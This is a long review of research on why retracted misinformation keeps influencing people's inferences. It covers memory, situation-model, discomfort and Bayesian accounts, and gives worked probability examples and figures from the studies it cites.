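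The retracted accusation still affected people's impressions in one of the three experiments, but participants fully discounted it in the other two. The experiment about the affair had around 100 people in each group, enough to detect a small-to-medium effect most of the time, but it could easily have missed a residual effect as small as the meta-analytic average. An earlier series of four experiments by the same team found no continued influence. Participants in that series updated their ratings as they read, which may have drawn their attention to the most recent information. The new experiments asked for ratings only at the end, and the effect still did not appear consistently.

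One reason may be that the retractions were unusually hard to miss. They began with "RETRACTION" and also capitalized "NOT", whereas the police investigator in the fire story just sends another message. Prior beliefs may also matter. The same paper notes that in Thorson's study of political candidates, a corrected allegation continued to hurt a candidate only among participants who supported the other party. Participants who read about John had no comparable reason to think badly of him.

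*(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Connor Desai, 2018) describes a mock-trial experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which a judge told jurors to disregard a wiretap. When the judge said the tape was inaudible, jurors returned guilty verdicts about as often as those who had never learned of it. When the judge said the police had obtained it illegally, guilty verdicts were about twice as common. An illegally obtained recording can still be accurate, so these jurors may have relied on it as good evidence. A retraction that gives people a reason to doubt the evidence can return verdicts, at least, to the rate among people who never learned of it.

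### How much comes from the story and the questions

Connor Desai goes further and calls the continued-influence effect "a tenuous claim predicated on findings from a small set of scenarios." Comparing the fire with the van crash supports this criticism. In the crash story, readers who saw no retraction referred to the false claim that the driver had been drinking about 19 times as often as those who saw a plain retraction, compared with roughly three times for the fire. Connor Desai and Reimers had only about twenty people in each group, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 42, but even 8 is well above the range for the fire. Of the readers who saw a retraction of the drunk-driving claim, 65 to 77 percent remembered the retraction and never used the claim.

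Results vary even for the fire story. In the second of the 2022 experiments, 65 percent of readers acknowledged a plain retraction and still used the misinformation, compared with 27 percent in the first. For the second experiment, the researchers had added a fire department's list of common causes of industrial fires to give readers other possible answers. But the list mentioned flammable substances, so it may have encouraged readers to mention the paint.

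The questions could also create some of the effect. A reader who has seen only one possible cause may name it because nothing else comes to mind, or because the researchers clearly want an answer. *The Implications of Corrections: Then Why Did You Mention It?* (Bush, Johnson and Seifert, 1994) raises a related problem. People normally assume that writers mention things because they are relevant, so a claim that is later flatly denied leaves them wondering why it was there. Either way, the researchers would be counting answers that people do not really believe.

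If readers were mainly puzzled about why the story had mentioned the paint, an explanation should help. Bush and colleagues tried corrections that explained the mistake, for example by saying that the closet held coffee and soda cans, and found only a marginal benefit. In 2022, Connor Desai and Reimers told some readers that the original claim was a lie and others that it was an honest error, and neither explanation worked better than a plain retraction. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports an experiment in which researchers described the continued-influence effect to participants in detail before they read the story. Participants were then unlikely to think that the researchers wanted them to repeat withdrawn claims, but they still relied on the misinformation to some extent, though less than without the warning.

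The French replication is better evidence that the effect does not occur only because readers lack other answers. Every inference question listed three alternatives to the paint-and-gas answer, yet some influence remained. The options may have reminded readers of the paint, but the group that had never been told about it saw the same options, so the reminder alone cannot explain the difference between the groups.

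It is less clear how much merely mentioning the paint contributes. The students who read in 1993 that a shop across the street sold paint and gas generally remembered this but seldom used it to explain the fire, so a mention alone was not enough. Yet the online control readers who saw only a correction brought up the materials as often as exposed readers did. Location may explain the difference, because the correction mentioned a closet "reportedly containing" paint at the spot where the fire started, while paint across the street would not explain a fire in the warehouse.

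## Why corrected claims still enter people's inferences

Readers of the fire story can report that the closet was empty and still blame the paint a minute later. Psychologists have proposed several possible causes: the mental picture of the event that people build while reading, what comes to mind when they answer a question, the familiarity of a repeated claim, and the discomfort of giving up an explanation. More than one can operate at once, but they suggest different kinds of correction.

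### Filling the gap in the story

People who read about an event form a *situation model*, a mental picture of what happened, why it happened and what is likely to follow. It includes their own inferences as well as the information in the text. In the fire story, the paint and gas cylinders explain the smoke and the explosions, and they also suggest that someone stored dangerous materials carelessly. According to the *model-updating account*, which goes back to Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's original experiments, a retraction removes the cause but leaves everything the cause explained. Readers often keep the false cause rather than accept a story with no explanation.

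If so, a correction should work much better when it supplies another cause. Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiment with 81 students supports this. The reversal fraction was about 0.08 for the bare retraction and about 0.77 when the story also included evidence of arson. Both figures are rough, but the difference is large.

The students who read about arson mentioned the paint and gas directly almost as often as those who read no retraction, so they still remembered the claim. But they used it much less to explain the fire, as one would expect if arson had replaced it in their situation models.

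Alternative causes also weakened the effect in later experiments but often did not eliminate it, as Hey, Schaper and Bayen note in *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026). One possible reason is that the replacement does not explain everything the original cause did. For example, gasoline-soaked rags can explain a fire, but they explain explosions less well than gas cylinders do.

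Corrections work better when they offer an alternative cause, but this does not prove the model-updating account. A reader who knows of a second cause can give it as an answer whether or not they have updated their situation model. Separating these possibilities requires measuring the model before asking the final questions.

### Measuring the situation model

Hey and colleagues did this with 435 young adults in Britain. Participants read that dead fish had forced a waterworks to stop taking water from a river. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company for illegally dumping chemical waste. Another later said there was no evidence against the company and that its factory complied with all standards. Right after each man's statement, participants answered nine questions about the causes and consequences of the shutdown, such as the health risk of drinking the water. Trained raters scored how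 far the written answers agreed with the dumping claim. After 45 minutes of other tasks, participants rated six statements based on the claim, such as whether the company should take responsibility.

The researchers described each man as either a journalist who had reported truthfully in the past or a blogger who had shared something false or misleading. Half the participants learned this just before reading the man's statement. The other half learned it after answering the nine questions about the statement, but still long before the final ratings. If people decide what to believe by retrieving the relevant facts at the end, the men's credibility should matter in both groups. If they rely on a situation model they built while reading, it should matter only in the group that learned about it first.

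Source credibility mattered only to participants who knew the source in advance. In that group, a credible accuser strengthened agreement with the dumping claim (a standardized effect of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship), and a credible source for the retraction weakened it by about as much (−0.32). Among those who learned the source late, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. These participants had found out that the accuser was unreliable before they read the retraction, but knowing this made no detectable difference. Participants who did not yet know who the accuser was accepted the claim about as readily as those who knew it came from a credible journalist.

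The answers people gave right after the retraction predicted their final ratings, with a correlation of .57. This is weaker evidence for the account than the timing result, because the two sets of questions overlap. Someone who still suspects the company will probably show it in both sets, whether or not the first answers reflect a model that produces the final ratings. The timing result is harder to explain another way because it comes from random assignment. One alternative, which the researchers consider unlikely, is that people who learned about a source late failed to recall that information at the final test.

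One result does not fit a simple version of model updating. Among participants who knew the sources in advance, answers given before the retraction still helped predict final ratings, even after the researchers accounted for answers given after it. The retraction had apparently led people to form a second version of the model alongside the first, rather than overwrite it. Hey and colleagues connect this to Kendeou and O'Brien's theory of knowledge revision, in which new information competes with old information for activation but never deletes it.

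### When the claim comes back without its correction

According to the *selective-retrieval account*, the claim and the correction both remain in memory and compete for retrieval, so a question can bring back one without the other. For example, "What could have caused the explosions?" is more likely to remind people of the gas cylinders than of the message that the closet was empty. The claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort.

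*Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes how people who remember a correction also recall the claim it corrects, but can remember the claim without recalling the correction. This makes the problem worse because the claim is recalled more often and comes to feel more familiar. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* adds that people may also misremember the source of a claim, or may never have firmly linked the correction to it.

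On this account, a correction should work better if thinking of the claim later also brings the correction to mind. Researchers link the two with a *misinformation reminder*, which repeats the false claim, identifies it as false, and then gives the true information.

Wellons and Wahlheim (2025), in *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, tracked the eye movements of 52 American students to see how reminders work. The students first rated the accuracy of 72 headlines, half of them false, from 1 to 4. They then read a true headline on each topic. For a third of the false headlines, the true version appeared alone. For another third, it followed a label saying it would correct false information. For the rest, the students first saw the false headline again, labeled as false, and then the true version with its own label. Finally, they rated the original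 headlines again and said how sure they were that they had seen a correction for each.

Belief in the false headlines fell in all three conditions and ended lowest after reminders, though by a modest margin (d = 0.27 or more). A label without a reminder did not detectably reduce belief more than the true headline alone. Reminders also more than doubled the odds that students were certain they had seen a correction. When students were certain, their belief in the false headline fell by 1.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 when they were not.

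The eye tracker recorded when students looked at the words that distinguished the true headline from the false one. After a reminder, they looked at those words sooner, but not more often. They had also looked at those words sooner and more often in corrections they later remembered. Wellons and Wahlheim conclude that a reminder directs attention to what has changed, which helps people store the false and true versions together.

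The study's results have other possible explanations. Students saw two headlines on a topic after a reminder and only one otherwise, so the extra viewing time may have improved their memory. Remembering a correction was also only correlated with believing it, and convincing corrections may be easier to remember. The students rated the headlines directly, so the results concern stated belief and may not extend to inferences.

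### Reminders and inferences

Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, measured inferences. An eye tracker recorded 74 students in Sydney as they each read 12 two-part news stories. The first part gave a cause, for example that someone had deliberately lit a bushfire. In six stories, the second part left that cause unchallenged. In three, it gave a new cause without mentioning the first, for example that authorities had traced the fire to lightning. In the other three, it repeated the first cause and retracted it before giving the new one, for example by saying that authorities had ruled out the reported arson and that lightning was the cause. One of the inference questions was whether it would be lawful to punish someone for the fire.

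| Measure | No correction | New cause only | Reminder and new cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences that fit the old cause (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Recalled the old cause | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| Recalled the new cause | – | 65% | 77% |
| Recalled that the cause had changed | – | 32% | 53% |

Reminders made students more likely to recall the false cause but less likely to rely on it. This would be expected if reminders help people store the claim and its correction together. Some people would think it lawful to punish someone for a bushfire even if they had never read about arson. The experiment had no group that never read the false cause, so the scores do not show how much of its influence remained.

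The comparison is also flawed because only the version with a reminder said that authorities had ruled out the old cause. The other version left readers to work out that lightning had replaced arson. Some or all of the reminder's advantage could therefore come from the explicit denial rather than from repeating the claim.

The eye movements only partly support the idea that reminders direct attention. Students spent longer on passages that gave a new cause, even after the researchers accounted for length, and less time on sentences unrelated to the cause. With a reminder, they read the passage slightly faster, at 219 words a minute instead of 210, but spent about as long on the new cause as they did without one. Wong and colleagues suggest that reminders make the whole passage easier to understand. Their measures also differ from those of Wellons and Wahlheim, who found that reminders changed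 how soon people looked at the key words but not how often.

In a supplementary analysis, people who read more slowly relied less on the false cause when there was no reminder, but more when there was one. Slow readers may have been working out how the two reports fit together when they had no reminder, and struggling to do so when they had one. The researchers call the link between reading speed and reliance tentative.

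### The feared backfire

Experts used to advise correcting a false claim by stating the truth without repeating the claim. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even if it is false or implausible. A correction that repeats a claim makes the claim more familiar, so someone who later forgets the correction but recognizes the claim might believe it more than if nobody had tried to correct it. Psychologists call this a *familiarity backfire effect*, and it would mean a negative reversal fraction. The effect should be most likely when people have trouble recalling where they met a claim and what else they learned about it.

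Later studies mostly failed to find this backfire effect. According to Wellons and Wahlheim, reviews of the research attribute the earlier reports partly to unreliable measurement. A person's answer to a belief question varies somewhat each time they are asked. Someone who gives an unusually low rating before a correction will probably give a higher one afterward, even if the correction had no effect, and a researcher can mistake the increase for a backfire. Belief in corrected claims tends to rise again over time, especially among people who forget the correction, but in the studies that Wellons and Wahlheim describe, belief after corrections with reminders did not rise above its original level.

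Familiarity may still have an influence despite these findings. A reminder can make a claim more familiar and still reduce belief overall, because it also makes the correction easier to remember. The results also come from people who had already heard the claim. The control readers, who learned of the paint only from its correction, suggest that repeating a claim to people who have never heard it is riskier.

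A *worldview backfire effect* would have a different cause. Wittenberg and Berinsky (2020), in a chapter also titled *Misinformation and Its Correction*, describe experiments by Nyhan and Reifler in which some people held a false political belief more strongly after reading a correction that contradicted their politics. The proposed explanation is that people persuade themselves by thinking of arguments against unwelcome corrections. Familiarity plays no part in this explanation, so leaving out the false claim would not prevent the effect. This kind of backfire does not seem to be typical, since the election fact-checks that Coppock and colleagues tested lowered belief in false claims on average, though a few people may have come to believe the claims more strongly.

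### Discomfort

People may also resist a retraction because it makes them uncomfortable. Susmann (2022) argued in the talk *Corrections of Misinformation Can Make People Uncomfortable* that one source of this discomfort is a threat to a person's understanding of what caused an event. The gap in a situation model would then be unpleasant as well as inconvenient, and dismissing the retraction would bring relief. On this account, people can understand and remember a retraction but still have a motive not to believe it.

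Susmann and Wegener tested whether discomfort contributes to this effect in three studies published in 2021. In the first two, retractions made participants uncomfortable, and those who felt more discomfort later believed and used the misinformation more. The causation could run the other way, since people attached to a claim may be upset to lose it. In the third study, the researchers therefore changed how participants interpreted their discomfort. This affected how much participants continued to believe and use the misinformation, which suggests that the discomfort contributed to their belief and was not just a by-product of it.

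In a combined analysis of seven other studies, with 1,323 participants, retractions caused more discomfort when the misinformation agreed with a participant's existing attitudes. Greater discomfort predicted stronger belief in the misinformation, which in turn predicted using it in inferences. A combined analysis of three more studies, with 574 participants, used *misattribution*. In this method, researchers give people another apparent reason for feeling uneasy so that they are less likely to blame the retraction. These results also indicated that discomfort helps cause the belief. Douglas and Gibbon (2025), in *Discomfort explains the link between climate change attitudes and subsequent misinformation endorsement*, took the same approach to climate change denial. They added a second source of discomfort to see whether it would weaken the link between people's attitudes and the misinformation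 they endorsed.

On this account too, giving readers an alternative cause should help, because it restores their understanding of the event. Telling them how to interpret their unease should also help. But discomfort seems to work by making people doubt the retraction, and Susmann notes elsewhere that people who do not believe a retraction show a larger continued-influence effect. This account therefore does not explain why some readers accept the retraction and still use the claim.

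### A computational memory model

Most of these accounts exist only in words, which makes it hard to derive exact predictions from them. Hough and Larue (2024), in *Exploring Memory Mechanisms Underlying the Continued Influence Effect*, proposed a computational model of the memory processes involved. It uses ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human thought. Each item in an ACT-R memory has an activation level, and the item with the highest level is the one most likely to come to mind. In the standard equation, activation depends on how long ago the person met the item, on each occasion, and on how closely the item relates to the current question:

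activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …) + boost from the question + random noise

Here t₁, t₂, … are the times since each encounter. Suppose a reader read the paint claim 900 seconds ago and again 400 seconds ago, and read the retraction once, 225 seconds ago. The sum in parentheses is 1/30 + 1/20 ≈ 0.083 for the claim and 1/15 ≈ 0.067 for the retraction, so the claim is more active even though the retraction is more recent. A question about the explosions boosts the claim further, while a question about the investigator's second message boosts the retraction. The reader could therefore recall the retraction when asked about it and still blame the paint when asked about the explosions.

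Hough and Larue's simulations reproduced the basic effect of misinformation keeping its influence after a correction. They show that memory processes could be enough to produce this effect, even if people feel no discomfort or reluctance to leave a gap. But a simulation of incomplete model updating might give the same result, so the simulations do not establish that memory processes cause the effect in people. Hough and Larue have also published a version that adds emotional mechanisms, which is listed in the references of the 2026 talk *Cognitive models of information effects*.

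### Telling the accounts apart

Several of the best-known findings fit more than one account. An alternative cause fills a gap in the situation model, gives people another answer to retrieve, and probably relieves their discomfort. Reminders could help people revise the model as they read or help them retrieve the correction later. Both explanations also fit the finding that people believe misinformation less when they remember its correction.

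The timing experiment by Hey and colleagues separates the accounts better, because everyone had received the same facts before the final ratings and only the order differed. Its result is hard to reconcile with an account based purely on retrieval. *Dis(association) between belief and memory, continued influence effect and proactive interference* reports that participants still believed corrections less than the misinformation even when they recalled the corrections, which a failure to retrieve them cannot explain.

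People with more *working memory*, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind, should find it easier to fit a correction into a story. In an experiment by Wong and colleagues, working memory did not predict how much students relied on the false cause, which the researchers took as evidence against accounts based on integrating new information. But their two working-memory tests were unreliable, with correlations of only .31 and .35 between the two halves of each test, so they could easily have missed a relationship. Better readers did reduce their reliance on the false cause more after a correction, as one would expect if updating a situation model takes skill.

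The results on reminders are evidence against familiarity as the main explanation for the effect, since students who more often recalled the false cause relied on it less. The discomfort studies show that motivation can add to the effect, at least among people who doubt the retraction.

An alternative cause may also help more when people read about it in the story than when they first see it in the questions. Johnson and Seifert's students came close to the baseline when they learned of another cause while reading. Some influence remained in the French fire experiment, which offered other answers only in the questions. The two experiments differed in language, measures and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

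## When a Bayesian reasoner keeps part of a retracted belief

Some continued influence may not be an error, though psychologists who trace it to memory, gaps in a story or discomfort generally treat it as one. Someone who follows Bayes' rule treats a retraction as new evidence to weigh together with the original report. They compare how probable it is that both would appear if the claim were true with how probable it is if the claim were false. Their belief returns to its level before the report only if these two probabilities are equal. Often they aren't, because people sometimes retract reports that were right.

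### A small model

Suppose the claim is that the warehouse closet held paint. With probability r, the source of the report knows what was in the closet and reports the truth. Otherwise the source doesn't know, and asserts that there was paint with probability q whether or not there was any. A report is sound if the source knew and groundless otherwise, though a groundless report can still be true. Somebody retracts a groundless report with probability a and a sound one with probability b.

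Ideally b would be zero, but an investigator may look in the wrong closet, a company may pressure a witness, or a newspaper may withdraw a true story because it can't afford a lawsuit.

If the closet held paint, a report followed by a retraction can come about in two ways. A source who knew reported the paint and somebody wrongly retracted the report, or a source who didn't know guessed right and somebody retracted the guess. If there was no paint, only a groundless report is possible. So:

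P(report and retraction, if paint) = rb + (1 − r)qa

P(report and retraction, if no paint) = (1 − r)qa

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the two messages together:

likelihood ratio = 1 + rb / ((1 − r)qa)

This equals 1, and so returns the reader exactly to the prior, only if b = 0 or r = 0. If b is 0, nobody ever retracts a sound report. If r is 0, the source never knows anything, so the report should not have changed the reader's belief. In every other case, the reader should end up more suspicious of the paint than before the report.

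Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.30, and r = 0.7, q = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. The report alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.67, which raises the belief to 0.71. The report and retraction together have a ratio of 1 + 0.07/0.12 ≈ 1.58, which puts the belief at 0.40. The reversal fraction is only about 0.74, even though the reader has made no reasoning error.

A second way to calculate the 0.40 shows where the leftover belief comes from. After both messages, the reader should think it 15 percent likely that the source knew, down from 70 percent at the start. If the source knew, there was certainly paint. If not, the report carries no information and the chance of paint is still 30 percent. The total probability of paint is therefore 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30, or about 0.40. The reader can lose most of their trust in the source and still have more reason to suspect paint than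 someone who never heard the report.

The table changes b or r and leaves the other values as they were.

| Values | Belief after report | Belief after retraction | Reversal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7, b = 0 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 1 |
| r = 0.7, b = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| r = 0.7, b = 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| r = 0.7, b = 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| r = 0.7, b = 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
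| r = 0.5, b = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| r = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| r = 0.99, b = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The report raises the odds of paint, and the retraction leaves exactly b/a of that increase in place. In the worked example, the odds rise by 2 and the reader keeps an eighth of that, or 0.25. When b equals a, people retract sound and groundless reports equally often, so a retraction gives the reader no reason to change the odds. A reader who thinks that people wrongly retract one sound report in five would show a reversal fraction of 0.56, close to the roughly one-half implied by the meta-analyses of science misinformation. That match doesn't show that people reason this way, but it does show that a retraction that only half works is not by itself a sign of irrationality.

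The rows for r show why a trusted source's error is so hard to undo. The retraction always removes seven eighths of the gain in odds, but the remaining eighth is still large when the odds had reached 85 to 1. The model would therefore lead us to expect Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that more influence remains when the misinformation came from a credible source.

The analysis so far covers retractions that call a report groundless. A retraction can also deny the claim itself, as when the investigator reports that the closet was empty, and a Bayesian's belief may then end up below the prior. If such a denial is eight times as probable when there was no paint as when there was some, the combined ratio is 5.67/8 ≈ 0.71, and belief falls to 0.23.

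Readers don't give probabilities when they answer inference questions. A reader who gives the paint a 40 percent probability may still consider it the most likely single cause of the explosions and name it for that reason. A researcher who counts mentions of paint would score this reader the same as one who was certain.

### Networks built from people's own estimates

The model shows only that some continued influence can be rational. In *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019) tried to test whether people's own assumptions justify as much continued influence as they show. They used a *Bayesian network*, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends on what, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. Their network contained the claim (for example, that a drunk or speeding driver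 caused an accident), the reliability of the sources, and the two reports that made and withdrew the claim. The reports shared a single reliability if they came from the same police officer, and had separate ones if they came from two people.

They also drew an arrow from the first report to the second, because whoever issues a retraction has normally heard the original report. Madsen and colleagues argue that earlier researchers who called continued influence irrational had overlooked this dependence. The dependence can make a retraction either stronger or weaker evidence. If a colleague who usually repeats the first report contradicts it, that is stronger evidence than a contradiction from a stranger, while a contradiction from a rival who would contradict anything is almost no evidence. So the arrow alone doesn't justify keeping a belief, which also depends on the probabilities that go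 with the arrow.

Madsen and colleagues got those probabilities from 101 people recruited online. Before reading any of the four news stories, participants rated how reliable each source was likely to be and gave six conditional probabilities per story, such as how likely an unreliable officer was to make an incorrect statement. They then read the stories, rated their agreement with inferences that fit the misinformation, and stated how probable the claim was and how reliable each source seemed. The researchers chose these four stories from eight because they had produced the largest continued-influence effects in a pilot, so the experiment can't show how common the effect is.

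When the network used the group's average estimates, belief in the claim stayed above the prior after the retraction, and the sources lost credibility instead. Some continued influence was therefore warranted on people's own assumptions. Participants agreed with the inferences more than a control group did, but the probabilities they stated were lower than both the control group's and the prior. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should have kept relying on the misinformation but didn't. Participants also reduced the two sources' credibility about equally, although in the network the person who issued the retraction should have lost more.

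These comparisons all depend on the control group, which the paper describes in two incompatible ways. According to the method section, control participants read circumstantial information in place of the misinformation. But the captions and the explanation of the model fitting treat them as having read one report supporting the claim and nothing contradicting it.

If the control group never read the claim, the higher agreement with inferences after a retraction is ordinary continued influence. But the model's prior would then be wrong, because the researchers calculated it by subtracting the effect of a report from the control group's stated belief. If the control group did read an uncontradicted report, the prior makes sense, but it is very odd that people who read a retraction relied on the claim more than people who read only the report. The method section is probably right that the control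 group never read the claim, since that fits the results for inferences. Stated beliefs seem to have ended up lower than the model predicted on either reading, but the size of the gap isn't trustworthy.

A fuller paper, *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen, 2020), also had 101 participants and probably used the same data. It reports that participants on average endorsed the assumptions that make continued influence rational, showed the usual effect, and trusted sources less when they contradicted each other. In the individual analyses, many participants endorsed the necessary assumptions, but very few made the full update those assumptions imply. This isn't surprising, because the update requires revising belief in the claim and in each source's reliability together. A group's average can look Bayesian when hardly any of its members are,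 if some revise too much and others too little.

Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, built a separate network for each participant. They told 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans in the United States about Henry Light, an invented politician. One prosecutor accused him of taking a bribe, and another later denied it. The accusation raised belief by about 8 points out of 100, and the denial brought it back to within about 3 points of where it had started, whichever party Light belonged to. Participants' beliefs changed less after the accusation than their networks predicted. After the denial, their average beliefs did not differ significantly from the predictions, and predicted and actual beliefs correlated at .51 across individuals.

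The fit is better than in the earlier study, but the test was easier. Participants had only eight points to reverse, and because they answered the same question on the same slider three times, they may have gone back to their first answer.

Participants rated the accuser's reliability 18 points lower than that of prosecutors in general when Light belonged to their own party, but only 10 points lower when he belonged to the other. This difference could reflect prior beliefs rather than party loyalty, because people think a bribe less likely when the politician is one of their own, and an improbable accusation is evidence against the accuser. In the worked example, the report alone lowers the probability that the source knew from 0.70 to 0.58 because the claim was already unlikely. The ratings also fell by 18 points when the story didn't mention Light's party, so participants weren't treating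 accusations against their own side with special suspicion. They were more lenient toward accusers of the other side, and that needs explaining.

### Who made the claim and who withdrew it

A simpler test is to vary the credibility of the sources and see whether belief changes with it. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) varied the credibility of both the person who made a claim and the person who retracted it, in experiments with 151 and 146 people. When the original source was more credible than the retracting one, participants relied on the claim much more than a control group that had read neither message (d above 0.82). The effect disappeared when the original source was less credible, and both results are what we would expect from a Bayesian reasoner.

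In the second experiment, the claim also kept its influence when the two sources were equally credible (d above 0.51). Hey and colleagues argue that a rational account can't explain this, and that memory errors must be part of the story. This is right if the two sources are independent and say exactly opposite things, because the two likelihood ratios then cancel, but it may not be right for their own materials. The 2025 experiments appear to have used the same story about poisoned fish as their later one, in which the retraction begins by saying that there was no evidence against the company. That is weaker than evidence that nobody dumped anything, so a retraction from an equally credible source might still leave a Bayesian with some suspicion. Memory errors remain plausible, but the claim's continued influence at equal credibility doesn't prove them.

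The Usher Institute's *Belief updating in the face of misinformation* (2025) summarizes four experiments in which Sanna and Lagnado also found that people weigh the source of an accusation against the source of its denial. *Is there a psychological vaccine against untruths?* (Sanna, 2025) describes two versions. In one, the denial of Henry Light's bribe came either from a source such as a prosecutor or a government report, or from one such as a celebrity or a satirical news channel. In the other, every source was a prosecutor, but some had good reputations and others had no experience and a record of misconduct. Participants gave up the accusation when a reliable source denied it, and kept it when an unreliable source contradicted a trusted prosecutor.

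A source's credibility has two parts: *trustworthiness*, its willingness to say what it believes, and *expertise*, its ability to get things right. Guillory and Geraci found in 2013 that retractions worked better from trustworthy sources but no better from expert ones. In *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) suspected that expertise had shown no effect because some of the "experts" were poorly chosen. For example, the experts on whether a politician had taken a bribe included the politician. They wrote new stories with more conventional experts and tested them on 53 students, who each read six. Reliance on the misinformation, on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged 5.3 without a retraction, 5.0 to 5.2 after retractions from untrustworthy sources, and 4.3 to 4.6 after retractions from trustworthy ones. Expertise again made no detectable difference.

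A Bayesian should care about both. An expert can tell a groundless report from a sound one, which raises a and lowers b. But if the retracting source would deny the claim regardless of the facts, a and b are both close to 1 and its expertise doesn't help. The small model therefore implies that expertise should matter only when the source has no strong motive to issue the retraction.

Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, found roughly this pattern. They noticed that many of the experts in earlier experiments had a personal stake in the retraction. In their version of the warehouse fire, the investigator who found no evidence of paint either had over 20 years in the police and had investigated hundreds of fires, or was on his first case. Some participants also learned that he owned a lot of the company's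 stock, which would lose value if paint had been in the room.

Among 226 online participants, the investigator's experience made the retraction about 0.8 points more believable on a seven-point scale if he had no stake, and lowered belief in the paint by about as much. If he owned stock, experience didn't help, and the experienced investigator was slightly less believable. In a second study with 353 students, experience added about 0.7 points if he didn't own stock but made no difference if he did. The effect on inferences was weaker. In the first study, participants made slightly fewer inferences based on the paint when a disinterested investigator was experienced, but the difference was not significant. A source's expertise may thus affect people's stated beliefs more than their inferences.

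Suspicion of the retraction corresponds to a high value of b. In 2010, Guillory and Geraci asked participants what they thought motivated the retraction. Most thought it corrected a mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up, and this minority relied more on the original claim. Under this model, a person who believes that the powerful routinely suppress true accusations has good reason to ignore denials, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether that belief is reasonable.

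Ecker and Antonio point out that, in Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, the retracting source's credibility did not significantly affect how much influence remained. This doesn't fit the Bayesian account, in which that credibility determines a and b and so should matter a good deal. The experiments above suggest that it does matter when researchers vary it deliberately. The meta-analysis may have missed the effect because it compared separate studies, most of which used retractions from fairly credible sources.

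Discrediting the source of a claim should also reduce belief, because it lowers r. Ecker, Prike and colleagues tested this in *Don't believe them!* (2024) with 292 Americans and five invented news articles. In one, a researcher said a blood pressure drug relieved symptoms of menopause. A gynecologist then said this was false, or that the researcher had hidden funding from the drug's maker, or both. Revealing the conflict of interest reduced reliance on the claim, but by less than the correction did, and the two together reduced it most.

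The effects of retracting the claim and discrediting its source were not additive, as expected from the small model. If discrediting the source lowers r from 0.7 to 0.2, belief in the worked example drops from 0.71 to 0.39 without a retraction, but only from 0.40 to 0.31 with one.

As with retractions, attacks on honesty seem to lower belief more than attacks on competence. Ecker and colleagues describe an experiment by Barnes and colleagues in which accusing a scientist of fabricating data or having a conflict of interest reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as refuting them did. Calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. A sloppy scientist's claims are weaker evidence than a careful one's, so a Bayesian should have lowered belief at least somewhat.

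### Can the rational account fail?

The model's obvious weakness is that a researcher who chooses the reliabilities after seeing the answers can call almost any answer rational. In the worked example, any final belief between 0.30 and 0.71 is rational for some value of b. A final belief of 0.60 is rational if the reader thinks people wrongly retract 43 percent of sound reports. Even a reader who believes the claim more after the retraction can be a good Bayesian if b is larger than a.

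The natural remedy is to ask people for their probabilities in advance, and both network studies did so. This helps less than one might hope, because the questions are hard and people will give a number even if they have never thought about the matter. For example, Sanna and colleagues asked participants to imagine that Light had not taken the bribe and that the prosecutor was unreliable, and then to say how likely the prosecutor would be to report a bribe.

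The researchers also chose the network diagram. Madsen and colleagues included an arrow from the first report to the second, and under their network people should keep some of their belief. Sanna and colleagues left out that arrow, and under their network people should return to roughly their initial belief. Both teams could describe the outcome as rational. Sanna and colleagues acknowledge that answers can be consistent with each other without being rational, and suggest having participants supply the network as well.

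A better test uses predictions that hold for every choice of numbers. One is that the order in which evidence arrives does not affect a Bayesian's final belief. Learning that an accuser is an unreliable blogger should therefore matter as much after the accusation as before it. In Hey and colleagues' experiment with 435 people, this information mattered only when participants learned it before the accusation.

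Participants who learned about the sources late did understand the descriptions. When they saw the descriptions again at the end, they rated the bloggers as less credible than the journalists, just as the other participants did. But they had apparently not used this difference in credibility to revise their beliefs about the dumping, and no values of r, q, a and b make that failure to revise rational.

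Readers in the conflict-of-interest experiment did use information about a source that came after the claim, but the gynecologist revealed the conflict immediately afterward and told them to disregard what the researcher had said. People can apply late information about a source when someone points out what it means for the claim, but they seem less likely to work that out unprompted.

Another prediction is that people who fully believe a retraction should keep none of the retracted belief, because for them b is effectively zero. O'Rear and Radvansky reported in 2020 that continued influence may arise only among people who don't believe the retraction, which would remove most of the puzzle. Ecker and Antonio tested this in both of their experiments and got different results. In the first, students who strongly believed a trustworthy retraction scored between 2.9 and 3.8 for reliance on the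 misinformation. That experiment had no group that never saw the misinformation, but such a group in the second experiment, which used four of the same six stories, averaged 3.1. The believers in the first experiment may therefore have shown little or no continued influence, although there were only 8 to 15 of them in each group.

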